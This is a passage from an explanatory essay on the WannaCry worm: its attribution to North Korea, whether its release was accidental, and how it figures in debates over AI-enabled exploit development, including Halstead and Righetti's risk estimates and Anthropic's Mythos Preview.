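Hackers reuse each other's code, and somebody could have copied code from Lazarus to frame North Korea. Shields replied that this is difficult without the source code, and one security company told the FBI that certain snippets in WannaCry appear only in Lazarus malware. The incriminating table was in the February version, which hardly anyone saw, and later versions communicated through Tor instead. Somebody planting evidence would have wanted it in the May version, which was going to be widely examined. They would also have needed access to computers that Lazarus was using.

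*In Media Res* (2018), emptywheel's sceptical blog post about the complaint, objects that Shields's timeline omits the Shadow Brokers' offer in January 2017 to sell files that included the exploit. Somebody at the North Korean address was visiting Microsoft's technical website from 23 March, three weeks before the exploit became public. In emptywheel's view, including the January offer makes other culprits far more likely.

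It is hard to see why. Shields acknowledged that he did not know which pages the visitor had read, and early interest in the flaw from a North Korean address would hardly be evidence against North Korean involvement. If BAE Systems is right about the copied code, the worm's creators also used material that anyone could download from 9 May.

The ransom notes are another reason for doubt. The security firm Flashpoint concluded that a fluent Chinese speaker had written the Chinese version, while the Korean one looked like a machine translation from English. The writers could have been Chinese, or Koreans hiding their language. The finding also fits the US account, since Park had worked in the Chinese city of Dalian with other North Korean programmers.

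North Korea has denied responsibility, and its foreign ministry said after the charges that Park did not exist. No court has tested the evidence, and Park appears to have returned to North Korea by 2014. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), unsealed in February 2021, charged two more men and described them and Park as members of North Korea's military intelligence agency, but it added no new evidence about WannaCry.

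The evidence that Lazarus wrote WannaCry is strong, because code, servers and accounts all link the attack to the group. There is much less public evidence that North Korea's leaders ordered it. The indictment alleges that the hackers stole money mostly for the regime but sometimes for themselves, so even government hackers could have launched WannaCry without orders.

### Was the release an accident?

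One theory is that the worm escaped before its creators had finished it. This would explain why they left the kill switch's domain unregistered and had no reliable way to match payments to victims. The dates also fit, because if the creators copied the code that RiskSense published on 9 May, they had at most three days to build it into the worm and test it. Somebody at the North Korean address was still visiting the researcher's blog on 12 May, the day of the attack. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that the hackers "authored" the ransomware, but the indictment does not describe how it was released.

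The evidence also fits a deliberate but hasty release. The hackers had already used two versions of WannaCry against real victims, and they later collected the ransom money. Their payment system could work for a small attack, because a victim could send them proof of payment and ask for the key. The complaint mentions anecdotal reports of a few victims recovering their files this way. The hackers may have added a worm to ransomware designed for a few victims at a time, without preparing for hundreds of thousands. The evidence that they rushed is good, but nothing public shows that they released the worm by mistake.

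## What the attack is used to argue about AI

By 2019, writers were using WannaCry to introduce warnings about AI. The World Economic Forum's *AI is powering a new generation of cyberattack* (2019) describes the outbreak as "the beginning of a new era in cyberattack sophistication", although the head of Britain's National Audit Office had called it relatively unsophisticated. WannaCry contained no AI, but the hackers had obtained a powerful exploit that somebody else had written, and writers who cite the attack argue that AI might give many more people the same advantage.

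### Suleyman's argument

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, discusses WannaCry in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. The discussion is in a chapter on "fragility amplifiers", their term for effects of new technology that will shake the already brittle foundations of the nation-state. They argue that a weapon built by a state escaped and crippled a health service, and that a worm able to learn and rewrite itself would be far worse.

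The leak did happen, but a single case cannot show how often states lose such weapons. WannaCry was not a learning worm, but the prediction about one is plausible because the main things that limited WannaCry depended on the worm staying the same. Microsoft's patch blocked WannaCry's only exploit, and every copy of the original checked the same domain. A worm that could find new vulnerabilities might get past the patch, and one that could edit its own code might drop the check. Such a worm would need an AI model, running either on the infected machine or on a server that defenders could try to cut off.

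In *The Coming Wave*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force wrote that Suleyman's book of the same name "overstates the threat" of AI and synthetic biology. He objected that Suleyman concentrates on worst cases and neglects the possibility that people will adapt to the technology gradually. Shapiro (2023), in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, noted that Suleyman himself concedes his catastrophes are unlikely. Shapiro also thought that AI progress might stall, as it had before, and give societies more time, but it has not stalled in the three years since.

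The history of worms partly supports Worley's point about adaptation. After a series of large outbreaks, Microsoft introduced regular patches and better email filtering in 2003, and major worms then became rare. But these improvements came after the damage, and the NHS did not act adequately on the warnings it received before WannaCry.

### The leak as a natural experiment

Halstead and Righetti make a narrower argument that is easier to test. They ask how much more damage worms like WannaCry would do if AI helped more people develop elite exploits. They leave out worms that rewrite themselves, though they think these deserve study. They treat the Shadow Brokers' leak as a natural experiment, an event that changed one condition without researchers arranging it and let them compare what happened before and after.

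Their comparison uses researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individual hackers launched many of them. After Conficker in 2008, the list has no entry until 2017, when WannaCry struck 28 days after EternalBlue leaked and NotPetya struck 74 days after the leak. Halstead and Righetti distrust the damage figures in Johansmeyer's sources but accept that the number of worms declined.

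However, an experiment with one trial is weak evidence and cannot show how often a worm will follow a leak. A later case also complicates the pattern, because hackers may have used elite exploits against Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, yet Johansmeyer's list contains no worm from that year. This may be partly because owners installed the patch unusually fast, on 80 percent of servers within ten days.

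### Whether the leak made the attacks possible

The evidence that EternalBlue caused WannaCry's wide spread is fairly strong. The two earlier versions, which lacked the exploit, infected few computers, while the May version spread worldwide within hours.

NotPetya is a less clear case. Its Russian creators got into Ukrainian companies by compromising M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 percent of the country's firms used. Inside each network, the worm spread with EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance. It could also infect machines that had the March patch, because it used a freely available tool called Mimikatz to take passwords from computers' memory. The worm displayed a ransom note, but nobody could decrypt the files. It reached foreign companies, including the shipping company Maersk, through their Ukrainian offices. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in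 Ukraine.

The group behind NotPetya started work in December 2016, four months before the public leak, and may have had the NSA exploits by February. It could probably have done serious damage in Ukraine without EternalBlue, using Mimikatz and M.E.Doc. The worm could spread without the leaked exploits, but they made it spread further within networks.

Both attackers were also states, which may have had exploits of their own. Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for why they used a leaked one. Russia and North Korea may have lacked elite exploits until the leak, or they may have had some but kept them for espionage, because a worm attack reveals an exploit and leads to a patch. They had little to lose by using EternalBlue, since it was already public and Microsoft had patched the flaw. Halstead and Righetti think it probable that Russia could develop such exploits and less probable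 that North Korea could.

On either explanation, elite exploits were scarce even for states, and AI could make them less scarce. But if both states already had elite exploits of their own, the leak shows only that they will use up an exploit they do not value, and it is poor evidence about what amateurs could do with an elite exploit.

### Whether the exploit was the hard part

According to press reports, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the vulnerability behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, whereas ransomware comparable to WannaCry's sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the exploit was much harder to make than the rest of the worm.

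Their estimates of the labour involved show a smaller gap. They assume that one to five people worked on EternalBlue for a year, or 12 to 60 person-months. For WannaCry without the exploit, they estimate 3 to 25 person-months. The ranges overlap, and the middle estimate for EternalBlue, 36 person-months, is three times the 12 for WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti make clear that these figures are guesses. The figures also do not reflect the difference in skill between the two teams.

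The EternalRocks worm supports this conclusion. It appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It carried no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks of the press noticing it. Evidently, someone could build a complex worm quickly once the exploits were available. But nobody knows how many people built it or how skilled they were, so it does not show that an amateur could have done the same.

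WannaCry is evidence against the conclusion. The state hackers who created it had a finished exploit and still made serious mistakes, including the kill switch and the payment system. Anyone with an internet connection could also get EternalBlue, yet no criminal or hobbyist released a worm as damaging as WannaCry in the weeks after the leak. Halstead and Righetti infer that most or all of those who wanted to release one were unable to. They estimate that an individual professional hacker who already had an exploit would have only an 8 percent chance of being able to build the rest of a destructive worm within a year, and that a team of ten experienced hackers would have a 33 percent chance.

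An AI system that supplied only the exploit might therefore leave most amateurs stuck. Halstead and Righetti reply that a system good enough at programming to write elite exploits would probably help with the other parts too. That is a reasonable expectation about AI, but the events of 2017 cannot confirm it.

Capable hackers may also not want to release a worm. The criminals behind Conficker infected about ten million computers but barely used them because the worm had attracted too much attention. Halstead and Righetti estimated a 4 percent chance that any well-organised criminal or terrorist group would launch a destructive worm in a given year if it could. The median estimate among the cybersecurity experts they surveyed was 60 percent. Halstead, Righetti and the experts all agreed that at least one of tens of thousands of individual professional hackers would very probably be willing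 to launch one.

### How much damage AI could add

To estimate the danger, Halstead and Righetti divided attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each level, they multiplied the chance that somebody could launch a destructive worm by the chance that somebody would want to. If the results are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅). Multiplying this by the damage of an attack gives the expected damage per year. For example, a 20 percent chance of a $10 billion attack gives an expected damage of $2 billion a year.

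They then compared a world without further progress in AI with one in which AI enables 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop elite exploits. In this scenario anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards. The added damage from the first major worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

This figure could be too low because the model treats all attackers at one level as equally capable, so either every moderately skilled hacker can write an elite exploit or none can. If there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, as the survey suggests, a quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and it would take only one to launch an attack. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

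Part of the input came from a survey Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and eight cybersecurity experts took part. A second wave that winter had 17 respondents, only four of them experts. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

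Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. In the AI scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 percent, 3.5 times the figure without the scenario. The median superforecaster put it at 15 percent, a threefold increase. Under the scenario, expected annual damage from all destructive worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

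The increases are more credible than the totals. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused about $11 billion in damage, an average of less than $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025. Halstead and Righetti consider their respondents' estimates of $10 billion to $15 billion a year without new AI implausibly high.

### The $100 billion worst case

Halstead and Righetti also estimated what WannaCry could have done if it had no kill switch and used an exploit with no patch. They calculated that infections were doubling every 1.2 hours before Hutchins registered the domain. Eight more hours at that rate would have brought 24 million infections and $210 billion of damage. After 13 hours, the worm would have run out of vulnerable machines and caused $3.9 trillion of damage.

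Halstead and Righetti reject the larger figures. The worm would have spread more slowly as it ran out of new targets and people disconnected their computers, and a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. The insurer Lloyd's estimated in 2019 that a global ransomware worm spread by email would cost $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $100 billion for a worst-case worm in 2017, and think damage on that scale would be harder to cause today because security has improved.

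This worst case depends on a zero-day, which WannaCry did not have. Bovell's essay on a recent AI model, *Everything Runs on Software. None of It Is Secure*, opens with WannaCry and describes it as built on a zero-day, though the patch was two months old when the attack began. If AI finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, even the most careful hospital will have no patch to install.

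### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2025, Halstead and Righetti asked superforecasters and experts when AI would reach the level in their scenario. According to their summary, the median superforecaster answered 2029 and the median expert 2031. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old.

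The larger advance was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos produced 181. Mythos also wrote an exploit that gave an attacker full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system, over the network and without any action by the user. That exploit had every property of an elite exploit except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD.

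Halstead and Righetti now consider the survey's forecasts too conservative. They do not think AI has reached the level in their scenario, because nobody has released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards. They also note that expert teams with large computing budgets obtained the results, whereas the scenario concerns moderately skilled hackers working alone. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos would be enough. The most speculative part of their argument in 2025, the premise that AI will supply elite exploits, is now much better supported.

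Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Before attackers had anything comparable, it gave about 150 vetted organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in software. The NSA also kept a dangerous capability from the public with EternalBlue, but it warned Microsoft only once it believed that somebody had probably stolen the exploit.

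The survey had asked about a similar plan, in which selected defenders would get a model four months before anyone could download it. It had also asked about keeping the model on the company's servers and training it to refuse dangerous requests. The median respondent to each question thought the policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate, unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and many worried that a capable group would steal the model and sell exploits made with it. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

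WannaCry gives another reason for doubt, because a head start helps people find flaws and write patches, but users still have to install them. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 percent of users of common software install a patch within two weeks to three months. EternalBlue became public 31 days after its patch. Mythos, given recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, wrote its first demonstration exploit 31 minutes after the patch came out. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better AI to increase the risk from worms in the first few months after its release. The long-term effect is less certain, since software makers can also use AI to remove flaws before they sell a program.

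### Hutchins's reply

Writing on MalwareTech in September 2026, Marcus Hutchins, who registered the kill switch domain, used WannaCry to dispute security companies' claims that AI has made attacks move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. Attacks have been automated for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in less than a day, and in 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. The AI models behind chatbots are slow compared with ordinary programs like these.

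Hutchins also thinks that most criminals have little use for AI so far. He has studied their operations for over a decade and finds that they prefer whatever is cheap and easy, usually a paid, ready-made service. He accuses the security industry of exaggerating the threat. Security companies and the technology press spent weeks discussing PromptLock, the supposed first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

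His history is a good answer to the claim that automatic spread is a new danger, and it weakens Suleyman's use of WannaCry. It does not affect the argument about elite exploits, because in Halstead and Righetti's scenario the AI helps build the worm before the attack, and the worm itself can be an ordinary program that spreads as fast as WannaCry. Hutchins's evidence about criminals is relevant to who would use AI in this way, but a habit shared by most criminals offers little protection when a single group can release a worm.

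He also argues that established defences can stop even the fastest attacks without AI. He is right about WannaCry, since the March patch was enough to stop it. If the exploit had been a zero-day, there would have been no patch, but blocking port 445 at the firewall would still have kept the worm from entering an organisation directly from the internet.
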